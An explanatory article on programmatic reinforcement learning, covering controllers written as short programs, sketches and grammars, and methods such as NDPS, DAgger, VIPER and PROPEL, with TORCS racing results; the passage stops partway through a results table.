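# Programmatic policies: controllers and safety shields written as readable code

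## What does it mean to write a controller as a program?

A programmatic policy is a controller written as a short program. A controller, usually called a policy in the research literature, is any rule that takes what a system observes and returns its next action. Thermostats contain one, as do drones that hold themselves level. For hard control tasks, researchers now mostly train policies as neural networks, which compute actions from observations using many adjustable numbers called weights. A programmatic policy instead uses a few lines of arithmetic and if-then rules. Engineers have long written such rules by hand, and in programmatic reinforcement learning, researchers try to have a machine find them.

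### The control problem

A car's cruise control, for example, is a controller that reads some sensors once a second and sets the throttle. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including the speed, the slope of the road, the wind and the load in the boot. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the controller, here the speed and perhaps the distance to the car in front. The *action* is the throttle setting. The designer also chooses a *reward*, a number that scores each step. For cruise control, this could be minus the size of the speed error. The *return* is the total reward over one run. If a car spends ten seconds 4 km/h too slow and otherwise holds its speed, its return is −40.

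Roads and winds vary, so the same policy collects different returns on different days, and the sensible thing to maximise is the expected return, the average over many runs. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, stated the goal like this:

e* = argmax R(e), over all programs e in the allowed set

Here R(e) is the expected return of program e, and e* is the program with the highest expected return. (In their version, each later reward also counts for slightly less than the one before, which keeps the sum finite on an endless run.) Nearly all of this is ordinary reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The unusual part is that the allowed set contains programs, and somebody has to define which ones. In deep reinforcement learning, the set contains every possible setting of a network's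 weights.

Designers usually define the set of allowed programs with a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language for one kind of task. Its grammar specifies which programs are valid. For cruise control, the grammar might allow only sensor readings, constants, addition, multiplication, comparisons and if-then-else. Program synthesis is the automatic search through this set for a program that meets a specification or scores well on an objective. A designer who knows roughly what the answer looks like can narrow the search with a sketch, which is either a partial program whose gaps the synthesiser must fill or a stricter grammar that it must follow.

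Many of these languages offer one ready-made part that is much older than machine learning, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It adds up three terms. The proportional term is the current gap between target and reading, times a constant. On its own it has a flaw. Suppose the constant is 0.1 and a long hill demands a throttle of 0.4 just to hold the speed. The car then settles 4 km/h below its target, where 0.1 × 4 gives exactly 0.4, and stays there until the road levels out. The integral term cures this by adding up the gaps over time, so that a small stubborn error keeps pushing the throttle up. The derivative term depends on how fast the gap is changing, and it eases the throttle off as the car nears its target, which limits overshoot. A complete programmatic policy for the job could be this short:

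```
gap      = 100 - speed
throttle = 0.1 * gap + 0.01 * (sum of gaps so far) + 0.2 * (gap - previous gap)
if distance_ahead < 30 then throttle = 0
```

The integral and derivative terms depend on earlier readings, so Verma and colleagues define a policy as a function of the whole history of observations and actions. Their language has one operator that picks out a past reading and another that goes through a list of them. In practice, they compute the integral from only the five latest readings.

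### Structure and constants

The constants in the program above (0.1, 0.01, 0.2, 30) are real numbers that can be adjusted up or down. The structure is everything else: which sensors appear, which operations combine them, and where the "if" sits. A neural policy consists almost entirely of adjustable numbers. Its designer fixes the layout in advance, and training adjusts the weights.

A program can be much smaller than a neural network for the same task. Verma and colleagues trained a network to drive a simulated racing car and then found a program for the same task, though the network drove faster. The network had three layers of 600 nodes each, plus some smaller ones. If neighbouring layers are fully connected, there are 360,000 weights between each neighbouring pair of 600-node layers. One of their programs for the accelerator contains six different constants and uses two of the 29 available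 sensors. It holds the engine speed at one target when the car is very near the middle of the track and at a slightly lower target otherwise.

Why not train the program by gradient descent, as one trains the network? For each weight, gradient descent calculates how the score would change if that weight rose a little, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that improves the score. This calculation makes sense for a network because its output varies smoothly with its weights. Calculating the effect on return is harder, because changing the policy also changes which states the system visits. In his doctoral thesis, *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma (2021) points to the policy gradient theorem, which makes the problem tractable by removing the need to differentiate through that shift in states.

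Only some parts of the program can be adjusted in small steps. The 0.1 can, but there is nothing partway between a "less than" and a "greater than", or between an "if" and a "plus". The 30 is a number, but raising it to 30.1 changes nothing unless the distance falls between the two values, in which case the throttle drops straight to zero. On any recorded drive, the output therefore stays the same for almost all small changes to this threshold and jumps at a few values, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Gradient descent can tune some of the constants once someone has chosen the program's structure, but it can't choose the structure itself.

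The remaining option is some form of search, and the space is enormous. Choosing from ten symbols at each of eight positions gives a hundred million strings, mostly nonsense, even before setting any constants. Starting from a decent program and improving it by small edits is also unreliable. Verma and colleagues found that return varies irregularly between neighbouring programs, so an edit that looks trivial can make the car crash.

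### Learning from a teacher

A common way around this is imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's actions. For programs, the expert is usually a neural network, which gradient descent can train. The synthesiser then searches for a program that copies this neural teacher (many papers say "oracle"). This is easier than searching for a program with high return, because the synthesiser can compare the program's action with the teacher's in a single state. Return is known only after a whole run and combines the effects of hundreds of decisions.

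The obvious method, fitting a program to a recording of the teacher driving, tends to fail for a reason that matters in much of the later work. A good teacher stays in the middle of the lane, so the recording contains almost nothing else. Because the program never copies the teacher perfectly, it eventually drifts a little to one side, into a state that the recording does not cover, where its next action may be even worse.

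*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from an earlier bound on the mistakes made by a policy that copies an expert. If the copy errs with probability ε on the states that the expert visits, it can make up to T²ε mistakes in expectation over a run of T steps. The bound grows with the square of T because an error can occur at any step and can then lead to mistakes at every later step. With an error rate of 1 percent and a run of 100 steps, one would naively expect a single mistake, but the bound is 100, or one at every step.

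Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). In the first round, the expert drives and the learner trains on the recording as before. In the second round, the learner drives. The algorithm records the states the learner reaches and adds them to the data, each paired with the action the expert would have taken there. The learner then trains on all the data gathered so far, and the cycle repeats. The data therefore come to include the expert's advice for the kinds of trouble the learner gets into. The final policy is whichever version did best in validation.

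DAgger guarantees that the learned policy's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most about u × T × ε, plus a constant. Here, ε now means the error of the best available policy on the pooled data, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows in proportion to T instead of its square. If a single mistake can't be corrected, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T.

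That guarantee has two limits when the learner is a program. The "best available policy" means the best in the allowed set, so if the language cannot express a good copy of the teacher, more rounds will not help. The proof also assumes that the loss function is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) over the set of policies, which is not true of a discrete set of programs. It therefore seems safer to use DAgger for programs as a practical method without relying on the guarantee. The method still matters a good deal in practice. When Verma and colleagues removed the step that adds the states the program itself visits to the data, their synthesiser failed within twelve hours to produce a program that could complete a lap on either of two tracks.

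### Where the idea came from

People were searching for controllers in program form long before deep learning. *Cart centering and broom balancing by genetically breeding populations* (Koza and Keane, 1990) used what is now called genetic programming, which keeps a population of programs, scores each one on the task, and breeds the next generation from the better scorers. The tasks were to bring a cart to rest at the centre of a track and to balance a broom upright on a moving cart. The programs took the state variables as input, combined them with arithmetic, conditionals and mathematical functions, and returned a "bang-bang" command, meaning full force in one direction or the other. Later work extended broom balancing to three dimensions. *Automatic Generation of Nonlinear Optimal Control Laws for Broom Balancing* (1998) claimed, based on preliminary results, that evolved control laws can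 handle states they had not encountered before.

A separate line of work, unrelated to control, came out of programming-language research. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues presented a system that lets a programmer write the easy parts of a program, leave holes for the fiddly parts, and separately specify what the whole program should compute. They credit the concept to an earlier system, StreamBit. The synthesiser fills the holes so that the program provably matches the specification. It completed the most complex part of an implementation of the AES encryption standard in about an hour. Solar-Lezama gives a one-line example in *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis*. The programmer writes t = x * ??, where ?? is the hole, and asserts that t must equal x + x, and the synthesiser fills the hole with 2.

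Testing every way of filling the holes against every input would take too long, so the system uses a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). It starts with one random input and finds a filling that works for it. A checker then looks for an input on which the filled program fails. If it finds one, the system adds that input to a list, and the next filling has to work for every input found so far. According to Solar-Lezama, the method succeeds because a few well-chosen inputs are often enough to determine a program that works on every input.

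*Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, by Alur, Bodik and colleagues, gives the general form of the problem, known as SyGuS. The user supplies a logical formula that the program must satisfy and a grammar that the program must come from. One example asks for a function f of two integers with f(x, y) = f(y, x) and f(x, y) ≥ x. If the grammar allows only linear expressions such as ax + by + c, there is no solution. Symmetry forces a = b, but the inequality can hold for all integers only if a is 1 (otherwise some x breaks it) and b is 0 (otherwise some y does). If the grammar includes if-then-else, the program can return x if x ≥ y and y otherwise, which satisfies the formula. The choice of grammar also determines whether a solution exists when the program is a controller.

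The 2018 framework of Verma and colleagues kept the grammar but replaced the formula with a reward. With a formula, a program either satisfies it or fails with a counterexample, and the search can stop at the first success. With a reward, the synthesiser has to estimate each program's score by running it in a simulator, and the score alone can't show whether a better program exists. Scoring speed and distance from the centre line is much easier than defining good driving in logic, but a reward doesn't guarantee correctness. The sketching system returned programs that were correct by the standard of their specification, whereas a program with a high expected return may still crash on a bend that the simulator rarely produced. Anyone who wants to rule that out has to state safety as a separate property and prove it separately.

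### The claimed benefits, and two jobs for a program

Verma lists four weaknesses of neural models: they are hard to interpret, they are hard to verify, they are unreliable (the random starting weights can decide whether training works at all), and they have no built-in knowledge of the task. He argues that programs in a well-chosen language do better on each count. Others stress robustness, meaning that a program should keep working on a road it was not trained on. Small programs should also need little computing power, since a small chip can handle a few multiplications per step.

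These claims are not equally secure. That a small program takes little compute to run follows more or less from counting its operations. Readability is less certain. Verma and colleagues call their programs human-readable "by construction" and grant that experiments cannot easily demonstrate interpretability, so their claim rests on the choice of language rather than on observing people read the programs. *Generating Programmatic Solutions*, the abstract of a tutorial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, says only that programmatic policies "potentially" improve interpretability and generalisation. Claims about verification and robustness have to be tested empirically, and the results may well differ from task to task.

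It also depends on the program's job. In most of the work mentioned so far, the program is the controller. It chooses every action, so a readable program that drives badly is useless. The alternative is to let a neural network drive and use a program as a shield, which checks each action the network proposes and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. In the cruise-control case, the network would set the throttle, and the shield would step in only when the proposed setting could bring the car too close to the one in front. The shield's own return hardly matters, but the designer needs a proof that its replacement actions keep the car from colliding.

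## How does a sketch narrow the search for a controller?

Picture a cart with a pole hinged on top, and a controller that can only push the cart left or right. To illustrate how fast the number of possible programs grows, suppose the controller reads four numbers (the position and speed of the cart, the angle and speed of the pole) and can check whether each one is above or below any of ten thresholds. That makes 80 possible tests. The shortest programs just name an action, and there are two of them. A longer program picks a test, then puts one shorter program after "then" and another after "else". If N(d) counts the programs with at most d levels of tests, then

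N(d+1) = 2 + 80 × N(d)²

As levels are added, the number of possible programs grows from 2 to 322, then to 8,294,722, then to about 5.5 × 10^15. A computer that scored a million programs a second would take about eight seconds to score the two-level programs and about 174 years to score the three-level ones. Many of these programs do the same thing ("if the pole leans left then push left, else push left" is just "push left"), so a careful search can skip a lot of them. But the count is roughly squared at every level, so skipping duplicates soon stops being enough.

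Now suppose someone who understands the cart fixes the shape of the program in advance:

```
if ? then (if ? then push left else push right) else push right
```

The search only has to fill in the two tests, so there are 80 × 80 = 6,400 possible programs, about 1,300 times fewer than the two-level total. But if every good controller has a different structure from the sketch, the search cannot find one.

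### A grammar for driving

The 2018 framework of Verma and colleagues, Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning (PIRL), applies this idea to policies that collect rewards. Its small language has constants, variables, basic operations and two operators for working with past readings, `peek` and `fold`. For a sensor x, `peek(x, -1)` is the latest reading and `peek(x, -2)` the one before, while `fold` can add up a list of readings. Verma and colleagues wanted the language to offer few ways of writing the same computation, because a search wastes time on duplicates. A type checker rejects programs that make no sense, such as one that looks up the sixth reading in a history of five.

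They tested the framework mainly on TORCS, an open-source car-racing simulator, in a practice mode without pit stops or race strategy. The policy reads 29 sensors and sets the accelerator and the steering. In Verma's thesis, the reward at each step is the car's speed along the track, minus its sideways speed, minus its speed multiplied by its distance from the centre line.

The sketch for racing is a grammar that says, in effect:

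```
controller = c1 * P + c2 * I + c3 * D
test       = (a weighted sum of current sensor readings) > 0,
             or two tests joined by "and" or "or"
program    = controller,
             or: if test then program else program
```

P, I and D are the proportional, integral and derivative terms of a PID controller, and the c's are constants. The person who wrote this sketch believed that a car could drive well by switching between PID controllers, but did not know which constants to use or when to switch. The search has to find those and choose which sensors to read, while the sketch fixes everything else.

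If all three terms of a PID controller read the same sensor, there are 29 possible programs without a condition, one for each sensor, leaving the constants aside. With a single condition that tests one sensor and chooses between two such controllers, there are 29 × 29 × 29 = 24,389. The steering programs that Verma and colleagues published for both of their training tracks are among the 29. Each is a single PID controller that reads the car's distance from the centre line and steers to bring it to zero.

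### Neurally Directed Program Search

Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS) is an algorithm that fills in the parts of the program that the sketch leaves open. Before NDPS starts, a neural network learns to drive by deep reinforcement learning. This network, the teacher, drives one lap while NDPS records the sensor readings and the teacher's action at every step.

NDPS then needs a first program to improve on. It generates templates, which are programs with a complete structure and blank constants, by following the sketch's grammar at random and choosing sensors at random, with a preference for short results. For each template, it looks for constants that bring the program's actions close to the teacher's. The quantity it tries to make small is

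d = Σ ‖e(h) − t(h)‖

where e(h) is the program's action after the history h, t(h) is the teacher's, and the sum runs over all recorded histories. The algorithm then drives the closest imitators around the track and keeps the one that earns the highest reward. Verma and colleagues added this trial because they found NDPS quite sensitive to the program it starts from.

They mostly used Bayesian optimisation to fit the constants. It tries a few settings, estimates statistically how others would score, and then tries one whose estimate is either promising or very uncertain. It doesn't need a gradient, so it can handle the thresholds that make gradient descent fail.

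NDPS then repeats a cycle. Much as in DAgger, it has the current program drive a lap, then adds the states the program reached to the recorded data, along with the teacher's actions for those states. Next, it builds a set of similar programs by leaving the constants blank and replacing some parts with new ones generated from the grammar, again starting with shorter versions. It fits the constants of each program and keeps the one that comes closest to the teacher on the enlarged data. If this program earns more reward than the old one, the cycle starts again; otherwise, NDPS stops and returns the old one. NDPS therefore uses reward to pick the starting program and decide when to stop, but chooses among the similar programs in each cycle by how well they imitate the teacher.

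Verma and colleagues also tried fitting the constants with a logical solver. Each recorded state adds a constraint that the program's action must match the teacher's to within a fixed error. The solver usually can't satisfy every constraint, so it looks for constants that maximise the total weight of the constraints satisfied. This worked better than Bayesian optimisation on three small textbook tasks with only two or three possible actions. One was CartPole, a standard version of the cart and pole above, in which a run lasts at most 200 steps. Programs fitted by the solver scored 183 on average, those fitted by Bayesian optimisation 143, and the network 198. The task counts as solved at 195, so neither kind of program solved it. The solver could not handle continuous actions such as steering angles, so the racing experiments used only Bayesian optimisation.

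### Reading the accelerator program

For the harder of its two training tracks, Aalborg, NDPS found this program for the accelerator, rewritten here without `peek` and `fold`:

```
if -0.001 < position < 0.001 then target = 0.44 else target = 0.40

output = 3.97  * (target - rpm)
       + 0.01  * (sum of the last five values of target - rpm)
       + 48.79 * (previous rpm - rpm)
```

Here rpm is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1, and position is the car's distance from the centre line, with −1 and 1 at the edges of the track. Suppose the engine speed has stayed at 0.42 for five readings. On the centre line, the gap is 0.02, so the first term is 3.97 × 0.02 = 0.0794 and the second is 0.01 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.001. The third term is zero because the engine speed hasn't changed. The output is about +0.080, so the car speeds up. Off the centre line, the gap is −0.02, so the output is about −0.080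 and the car slows down.

The third term has by far the largest constant, so the program strongly resists sudden changes in engine speed. If the engine speed rises by 0.01 between two readings, that term alone lowers the output by 0.49, six times as much as the other two terms contribute in the example. The integral term has almost no effect, because it sums only five readings and can't keep growing as it did in the cruise control. When the gap is steady, adding it is equivalent to raising the first constant from 3.97 to 4.02.

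The condition also hardly ever applies, though a reader could easily take it for the main part of the program. On a track ten metres wide, a position between −0.001 and 0.001 means that the car is within five millimetres of the centre line, so the program probably just holds the engine speed near 0.40 for nearly the whole lap. The program for the easier track, CG-Speedway-1, has the same structure and reads the same two sensors, but its targets are 0.64 and 0.60 and its band is a tenth as wide.

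Neither the accelerator program nor the steering program takes any input about the road ahead, so the car starts to turn into a bend only after it has drifted from the centre line.

### Lap times, and what happens without each part

Verma and colleagues measured lap times as averages over a three-lap race. They also ran the synthesiser with one ingredient removed at a time and gave it twelve hours to produce a program that could finish.

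| Policy | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS, no conditions allowed | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| NDPS, no neural teacher | 2:07.09 | no program |
| NDPS, no sketch | no program | no program |
| NDPS, no states from the program's own laps | no program | no program |

The program is 13 percent slower than the network on the easy track and 45 percent slower on the hard one. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2018 figures come from three trained models, so small differences between the rows may mean little.

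Without the sketch, the synthesiser had to search the whole policy language and found no program that could complete a lap. Verma and colleagues explain that a program drawn at random from the full language is extremely unlikely to drive well. The sketch alone was not enough. With the same grammar but no teacher, the search found a program that took twice as long per lap on the easy track, and it found none for Aalborg.

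Forbidding conditions slowed the lap on CG-Speedway-1, the easy track, by 0.04 seconds, about as expected if the condition in that program almost never holds. When two programs lap within a second of each other, NDPS is supposed to return the one with fewer conditions, because differences that small can come from the car's starting position. By that rule, it should have returned the program without conditions for this track. Presumably it never found a good enough version in the same run. On Aalborg, the program without conditions was six seconds slower. A band a few millimetres wide seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, and the two programs may well differ in their constants too.

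### Smoother steering and missing sensors

The programs also steered more gently than the networks. Verma and colleagues measured the standard deviation of the steering commands over a race, which was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network on CG-Speedway-1, and 0.25 and 0.90 on Aalborg. Standard deviation is an odd measure of smoothness because it ignores the order of the commands. A car that turned steadily left for half the race and steadily right for the other half would have a high standard deviation without ever jerking. Still, if commands run from −1 to 1, their standard deviation can't exceed 1, so the network's 0.90 on Aalborg means it was near full lock in one direction or the other for most of the race. A car can't hold full lock for long and stay on the track, so the network must have been swinging back and forth.

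This may have as much to do with the reward as with the network. Rajabpour and colleagues halved the reward's weight on forward speed to favor more cautious driving, and the networks that then learned to finish a lap took 1:17 on the easy track and 2:24 on Aalborg.

In another test, Verma and colleagues made the engine-speed and position sensors unreliable, so that each reading went missing with a fixed probability. They chose these two because their programs depend on them, which makes the test harder on the programs than a random choice would have been. This is how far each car got before it crashed:

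| Readings missing | Track | Network | NDPS program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | CG-Speedway-1 | 21 m | 1,976 m |
| 50% | Aalborg | 71 m | 1,477 m |
| 90% | CG-Speedway-1 | 17 m | 200 m |
| 90% | Aalborg | 20 m | 287 m |

The program did far better, though it still crashed every time. With half the readings missing, it covered a little over half of Aalborg's 2,588-metre lap. The published programs do not use the other 27 sensors, so a fault in any of those would not affect them.

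### What a sketch costs

Much of the driving skill in these programs came from whoever wrote the sketch. Engineers have refined PID controllers for decades, and the program gets that knowledge from the sketch, while the network has to learn to drive from the reward. This is a sensible way to build a controller, but it means that comparing the program with the network partly measures the benefit of expert help. Verma and colleagues seem aware of this, since they claim robustness only "assuming a well-designed sketch".

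The other drawback is that the best policy may lie outside the sketch. The slow laps on Aalborg could mean that no program in the PID grammar drives much faster, or that NDPS failed to find one that does. Verma's thesis reports 25 training runs per method on that track. The median lap took 101 seconds for the network and 163 for NDPS. Regression trees, which are nested threshold tests that end in fixed action values, took 111 seconds when fitted to the same kind of teacher. Each method crashed in 40 percent of its runs, so the medians are comparable. A simple program can therefore imitate a teacher and lose only about ten seconds per lap. The rest of NDPS's loss seems to come from the PID grammar or from the difficulty of searching it.

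At least some of the gap comes from the search, because a later method that uses the same language but trains the network and the program together reached a median of 147 seconds. Part of that gain may reflect fewer crashes rather than faster driving, since the medians count a crash as an infinitely long lap and this method crashed in only 12 percent of runs. Its median is still well above 111 seconds. Verma argues that the slower language is worth accepting because trees are less readable, harder to verify and worse on new tracks, and don't let the designer put in partial knowledge of the task.

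### How long does a good program have to be?

With so many programs to search, it would help to know in advance how long a good one has to be. Nobody knows this for racing, but Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2025), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning: Navigating Gridworlds*, have an answer for a much simpler kind of problem. A flat square is divided into polygonal regions, each of which allows movement only in certain directions, and the task is to get from a starting point to a target region in as few moves as possible.

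The obvious language for this world assigns one direction to each region. This works on some maps, but on others it cannot express the shortest route. In the paper's example, that route crosses the same triangle twice, first to the right and later to the left. A program with one direction per region can't do both, so a longer search would not find this route.

Their own language describes a route as a series of subgoals. Each block of the program repeats its instructions until the route reaches a given edge, and each instruction specifies which edge to head for next from the current one, with a fallback if that edge is out of reach. They prove that if the target can be reached, some program in this language follows a shortest route and has size at most proportional to R⁴, where R is the number of regions.

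A map with R regions has at most R² edges, and each edge needs at most one block. The route has met only m edges by the time it reaches block m, and each edge needs at most 12 instructions within a block, so block m has at most 12m instructions. Summing from m = 1 to R² gives a bound of 6R²(R² + 1) instructions in total, which grows like R⁴.

For a map with five regions, this formula allows 3,900 instructions. The paper's five-region example, a route that spirals in towards the target, needs only one block with five targets, so the bound is very loose there. Still, it shows that program length need not grow extremely fast as maps get bigger. The bound assumes that each instruction takes a fixed amount of space, however precise its coordinates. The method also needs a complete map and movements without randomness, and a learning system usually can't count on either. In three dimensions, no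 algorithm can decide in general whether the target can be reached. Shabadi and colleagues leave open the question that probably interests most designers, which is whether much shorter programs could get close to the best route.

### Sketches that nobody writes by hand

If the main drawback of a sketch is the expert knowledge it requires, one remedy is to learn the sketch from examples. Medeiros, Aleixo and Lelis (2022) did this in *What can we Learn Even From the Weakest?* for the dice game Can't Stop and the real-time strategy game MicroRTS. They start with recordings of a player, sometimes from only three matches, and search for a program that copies that player. Whenever the search finds a better copy, they also test it against the opponent they want to beat. The copy that does best against that opponent becomes the starting point for a second search, in which the only goal is to win.

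In one version, the second search builds programs piece by piece, and the copy biases it towards programs with a similar structure. If the copy is "if b then c", the search favours "if ? then c" and "if ? then ?", which are sketches with different amounts filled in. In the other version, the second search starts from the copy and may replace any part of it, which is why Medeiros and colleagues call it a "soft sketch".

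Even a weak player can be useful to copy. In Can't Stop, copying a player that chose moves at random helped the search. A weak player still shows that a turn involves choosing an action or deciding whether to roll again, which a search that starts from nothing has to discover by playing. Scoring how well a program copies a player also takes less computation than scoring how well it wins, and it gives a more gradual signal, since a program can become a slightly better copy long before it wins a match. On large MicroRTS maps, one of the resulting programs beat COAC, the winner of the latest MicroRTS competition at the time, and no program from the comparison methods did.

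*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) uses a coding agent, a language model that can write code and use tools, to write the sketch. The agent writes a program with a single hole and specifies how large an expression may go in it. An ordinary search tool then tries every expression of the right type up to that size, plays the game with each completed program and records the reward. The agent can also list "antipatterns", expressions that would be pointless in that hole. For example, in "if the enemy is near then ?", it would be pointless to test again whether the enemy is near.

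After each round, the agent can keep the sketch, change the structure around the hole, allow larger expressions or divide the problem up differently. The tool tries every expression up to the size limit, except those the antipatterns exclude. If even the best result scores badly, the limit is too low, an antipattern has excluded something useful, or the structure around the hole is wrong. A human designer would learn little from a failed NDPS run, because that search covers only a small sample of what the sketch allows.

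## How can a neural network teach a program?

NDPS ranks similar programs by how closely they copy a neural network. But the network's training didn't account for what the programming language can express, so the program that copies it most closely may drive badly even if the network drives well.

Take a track with one bend and one straight of equal length, and a language so small that a program can only set one speed for the whole lap. The network drives at 20 km/h in the bend and 30 km/h on the straight, which is ideal. Suppose other speeds cost

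cost = 9 × (bend speed − 20)² + (straight speed − 30)²

so an error in the bend is nine times as expensive as the same error on the straight. By plain squared error, the program closest to the network drives at 25 km/h, and its cost is 250. A program that drives at 21 km/h is a worse copy, but its cost is only 90.

No program in this language can get the loss below 90, because the network behaves in a way that no program in the language can reproduce (the *representation gap*). The other 160 comes from choosing a program by how well it copies the network, and a better method could recover it.

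How much performance is lost in the copying depends on the task. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate existing neural teachers. The copies almost always matched their teachers on textbook control tasks. On simulated robots and Atari games, they fell short on average, even with the best imitation method for each group of tasks. The copies included small neural networks as well as linear formulas and decision trees, so the shortfall isn't due to programs alone. No type of copy was best on every task. Small networks tended to do better on the textbook tasks, and trees on the Atari games.

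### VIPER: weighting the costly mistakes

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, an algorithm that leaves the teacher unchanged but changes how much each error counts. VIPER fits a decision tree, which is a program made of nested if-then-else tests that end in actions.

VIPER uses a by-product of many training methods, the Q-function. Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then letting the teacher choose every later action. V(s) is the return if the teacher chooses the first action too. The weight of a state is

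w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a

which is the return lost by taking the worst possible action there. Suppose a player in the video game Pong can move the paddle up or down, and a recording of the teacher contains 100 moments of two kinds:

| State | Q(up) | Q(down) | Weight | Times recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball far away | 9.8 | 10 | 0.2 | 90 |
| Ball about to pass the paddle | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

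The smallest possible tree has no tests and always takes the same action. Ordinary imitation picks "down", which agrees with the teacher 90 times out of 100. Each of its ten mistakes loses 10 points, for a total of 100. VIPER gives the 90 states that favour "down" a weight of 0.2 each, or 18 in total, and the 10 states that favour "up" a weight of 10 each, or 100 in total, so it picks "up". That tree disagrees with the teacher 90 times but loses 18 points in total.

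The weight is the loss from choosing the worst action. With only two actions, that is the only possible mistake, but with more, a state can get a large weight because of one disastrous action the tree was never likely to choose.

VIPER collects data in rounds, as DAgger does. In each round, it samples states from all the data with probability proportional to their weights, then passes the sample to CART, a standard algorithm for fitting trees. On average, this sampling has the same effect as weighting the errors, so CART needs no changes.

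Bastani and colleagues use the example of a corridor to show that a policy can agree with its teacher at most steps and still perform badly. The teacher walks left and, just before the end, steps down to a large prize. A slightly smaller prize lies at the right-hand end. A policy that always goes left agrees with the teacher at every step except the step down, and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right earns nearly as much as the teacher, despite disagreeing with it almost everywhere.

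DAgger's guarantee has the same weakness, because the factor u in its bound, u × T × ε, is set by the worst mistake and applied to all of them. With weighted errors, the bound becomes T × ε plus a constant. Here ε includes the severity of mistakes, so the bound stays small if the policy is accurate in the states where mistakes are serious. But the proof, like DAgger's, requires a convex loss, so the guarantee doesn't apply to VIPER's trees.

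In practice, the weights make the trees much smaller. On Atari Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as input instead of pixels, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. On a cart-pole task, a tree with one test and two actions was enough for a perfect score. However, VIPER's trees are not the best available for their size, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

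When a training method produces action probabilities but no Q-function, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability as Q(s, a). If the teacher gives two actions equal probability, the weight is zero. If it gives them 99 percent and 1 percent, the weight is ln(0.99) − ln(0.01), or about 4.6. This seems a weaker guide than a Q-function, since a network can give actions very different probabilities even when the choice between them barely affects the outcome.

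A tree can match almost any teacher more closely by growing, so the representation gap for trees depends mostly on their size. For a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree that scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes. Programs in languages such as the PID grammar for racing can't narrow the gap by growing.

### PROPEL: moving the teacher towards the program

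Weighting would solve the two-speed example, since counting the bend nine times as heavily gives 21 km/h. But VIPER's weight depends on the worst available action, which is less informative when the action is a steering angle, because the worst action on a road is probably to turn the wheel as far as it goes in nearly every state.

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, change the teacher instead. Their method, PROPEL, starts with a program π and adds a neural network f to its output:

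h(s) = π(s) + λ × f(s)

λ is small, so the network only corrects the program. If the program sets the throttle to 0.40 and the network adds 0.03, the throttle is 0.43. PROPEL repeats two steps. In the *update*, it holds the program fixed and trains the network by gradient descent to improve the return of the combined policy h. In the *projection*, it uses h as the teacher and searches for a program that copies it, in the style of DAgger. The new program replaces the old one, and a fresh network starts correcting it. Each teacher is a slightly improved version of the current program, so it should be much easier to copy than a network that learned alone.

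This is a form of *mirror descent*, a method for minimising a cost when only some solutions are allowed. The method takes a step downhill as if everything were allowed, then moves to the nearest allowed solution. Here, a solution is a whole policy, and the allowed ones are programs. If squared difference measures distance, the two steps are

h = π − η × (gradient of the cost at π)

new π = the program closest to h

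where η is the step size.

In the two-speed example, the method starts from the closest copy, 25 km/h in both places. The gradient is 18 × (25 − 20) = 90 in the bend and 2 × (25 − 30) = −10 on the straight. With η = 0.05, the update gives 20.5 km/h in the bend and 25.5 on the straight. The language can't express two speeds, so the projection takes their average, 23. The next two rounds give 22 and 21.5, and over the three rounds the cost falls from 250 to 130, 100 and 92.5. Each round halves the distance to 21, the best single speed. The method doesn't need the ideal driver's speeds, 20 and 30, as input.

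The theory makes the same comparison. Verma and colleagues prove that, over T rounds, the average expected cost of PROPEL's programs exceeds the cost of the best program in the language by at most an amount of order

σ × √(1/T + ε) + β

Here, σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, β is their systematic error and ε is the error of the projection. These errors don't build up from round to round, but extra rounds can't remove them. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0, the bound stays above about 0.1σ however long the method runs.

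The proof assumes that the cost is convex over the space of policies, meaning that a blend of two policies never has a higher cost than the average of their two costs. Driving can easily violate this assumption. One policy may safely pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, but their blend drives into it. The theorem is a good reason to expect the two steps to work together, but its guarantee doesn't extend to a racing car.

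The racing results are median lap times in seconds over 25 training runs. The number in brackets is the share of runs that crashed, and a dash means that more than half crashed.

| Policy | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written PID controller | 313 (0%) | 323 (0%) | 244 (0%) | 340 (0%) | 403 (0%) |
| Neural network | 79 (24%) | 90 (28%) | 101 (40%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
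| NDPS program | 108 (24%) | 127 (28%) | 163 (40%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
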